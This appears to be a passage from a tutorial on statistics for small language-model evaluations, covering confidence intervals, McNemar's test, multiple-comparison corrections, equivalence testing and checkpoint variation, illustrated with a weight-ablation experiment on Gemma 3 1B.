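The "±1.96 standard errors" rule is based on the central limit theorem (CLT) and assumes that averages follow a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests of various sizes with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, also did badly.

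The rule fails completely when a model gets every question right. For 20 right answers out of 20, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which implies no uncertainty. For the same result, Wilson's interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single model, runs from 83.9% to 100%. The exact intervals in the earlier table of failure rates are also safe, though somewhat wider than necessary.

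For paired comparisons on small sets, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method and provide code for it. The method starts from a broad range of possible accuracies and keeps those that fit the data. The exact version of McNemar's test also remains valid, but its two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.05 with fewer than six flips, however large the prompt set is. Five flips, all of them losses, give a p-value of 0.06. With 500 prompts and 65 flips, the choice of method makes little difference.

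### Many components, many chances

Suppose the tester removes the outliers from 20 layers, one layer at a time, and none of the removals has an effect. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so the threshold for 20 tests is 0.0025. The p-value of 0.0026 from the worked example is convincing for a single planned test but would narrowly miss this threshold. Holm's method is a little less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

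The correction also raises the number of control ablations needed. With 99 random sets, the p-value can't be lower than 1/100, so no layer could pass a threshold of 0.0025. That would take at least 399 random sets per layer. It often takes less computation to pick the most promising layer using half of the prompts, then test only that layer on the other half with the ordinary threshold.

The number of tests includes every prompt set, measure and threshold that the tester tried while looking for an effect. The 99 random ablations do not count as tests, because the tester makes no claim about any of them individually.

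### Why "no significant drop" does not mean "no damage"

emre570 also claimed that outliers are essential to context. Suppose the tester asks both models 100 questions about short passages, and the ablated model loses 9 answers and gains 5. The loss is 4 points and McNemar's test gives p = 0.42, so it is not significant. But the 95% interval runs from −3.3 to 11.3 points. The ablation may have had no effect, or it may have cost the model a tenth of its answers. A small enough test will almost never find a significant drop, whatever the ablation did.

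To claim that there is no important damage, the tester needs an equivalence test. The tester now assumes that there is an important effect and tries to rule it out. In the usual version, the whole 90% interval must lie between −5 and +5 points, where 5 points is the smallest effect of interest set in the plan. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a loss of 5 points and one against a gain of 5 points. The result on the 100 reading questions fails this test because its 90% interval reaches about 10 points.

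Now suppose the tester uses 500 reading questions, with 30 losses and 24 gains. The loss is 1.2 points and the 90% interval runs from −1.2 to 3.6. The tester can report that any average loss on such questions is probably below 5 points. With a limit of 3 points, the same data would be inconclusive, so the tester has to choose the limit beforehand.

Kaplan's study of cheaper models shows both outcomes. Storing a Qwen model's weights in 4 bits changed the average rating by 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.12, well within the limit of 0.3. Storing them in 3 bits lowered the average by 0.70 points.

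A finding that two models are equivalent holds only under the conditions tested. In the study of disposition drift, Kaplan trained versions of a reasoning model on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful. Even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. But when Kaplan switched off the step-by-step reasoning, the same models behaved worse as the share of harmful advice increased.

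The two invented results also don't show that the ablation harms Python more than reading, even though only the Python loss is significant. The tester has to test the difference between the losses directly:

5.0 − 1.2 = 3.8 points, with a standard error of √(1.6² + 1.5²) = 2.2

The 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 8.1, so the ablation may harm both abilities equally. Showing that an ablation harms one ability specifically takes a larger test than showing that it does damage.

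### One checkpoint, then five

All 500 questions go to one model, so the interval of 1.9 to 8.1 points doesn't measure how much the damage would differ in another model. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) describes an ablation result that looked secure until the experimenter tried other checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training.

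The experiment used a ring of tokens in which a model repeatedly replaced each token with one it predicted from its neighbours. Vera Zúñiga ran two copies of the ring that differed in a single token, using the same random numbers for both, and counted how often the difference persisted. At the final checkpoint, it persisted in 97.7% of runs with the intact model. Ablating an early attention block lowered this to 18.1%.

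Vera Zúñiga then ablated a second attention layer along with the first. The figure rose again for five different choices of second layer, and all five results were still significant after a Bonferroni correction. This seemed to show that removing more of the network made its output livelier.

That conclusion did not hold when Vera Zúñiga repeated the experiment at five checkpoints. At one earlier checkpoint, the figure was 58.1% after the first ablation. Ablating one of the extra layers then lowered it to 39.7%, and ablating another raised it to 78.1%. Across the checkpoints, an extra ablation tended to move the figure partway towards a middle value. The figure rose at the final checkpoint because it was already near the bottom.

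More runs at the final checkpoint would have made the wrong conclusion look even more certain. The Bonferroni correction accounted for chance results across layers but not for differences between checkpoints, because all the layers came from the same one.

The same project got its error bars wrong twice. First, a whole batch of runs shared one random order, which made the runs resemble one another. This shrank the error bars about eightfold and reversed a conclusion. Later, an analysis of a difference between four quantities used the average of their standard errors instead of the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, which is twice as large when all four are equal. This mistake produced a finding that Vera Zúñiga withdrew the same day.

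emre570's conclusion was about language models in general, so a tester would have to repeat the whole experiment in other sizes of Gemma 3 and in at least one other family. Each model needs its own controls, and the tester should report each result separately. If five models all lose accuracy, that is more informative than an average that one badly damaged model could produce alone.

### Reporting everything

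The report should give the number and location of the zeroed weights, the settings, and the lost and gained counts for every run, not just the totals. With these counts, readers can repeat the calculations. It should also list every prompt set, threshold and replacement value the tester tried, any change to the plan with the reason for it, and any answers left out. If the tester publishes the individual scores, others can use them to plan their own sample sizes.

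If the report prints examples, the tester should pick them at random from both the lost and the gained answers.

### A cheap version for one graphics card

A tester can run most of this at home. Kaplan generated all the text for the study of cheaper models on a single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. Gemma 3 1B takes up about 2 gigabytes in bfloat16, so it fits easily on an 8-gigabyte card like emre570's.

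A reduced version keeps the 500 questions, the automatic scoring and the second run of the intact model, but uses only 19 random ablations. That is the smallest number that can give p = 0.05, and it does so only if ablating the outliers does more harm than each of the 19 random ablations. The 22 runs produce 11,000 answers, which take about half an hour if they average 150 tokens and the GPU generates 1,000 tokens per second in batches. At the same speed, the full set of 99 random ablations takes just over two hours, so it is worth running if the tester can leave the computer on.

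SciPy, a free Python library, can calculate Wilson's interval and the coin-tossing probabilities in McNemar's test. *evalci* (2026) describes another Python library, which handles paired and clustered comparisons and reads the output of common testing programs directly.

Given the invented results and the full set of controls, the tester could write, "In Gemma 3 1B, zeroing all weights beyond ±5.0 lowered success on simple Python questions by 5.0 points (95% interval 1.9 to 8.1). Of 99 random sets of similar weights, 2 did at least as much harm." If the loss had been close to zero and the 90% interval supported it, the tester could have written that the loss was probably smaller than 5 points.

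Neither result would justify a claim about creativity, reasoning in general or other models. Each of those claims needs its own prompts, and the last also needs more models. But because the program counts the loops in every run, an evening's work would be enough to show whether the loop in emre570's second example was part of a pattern.
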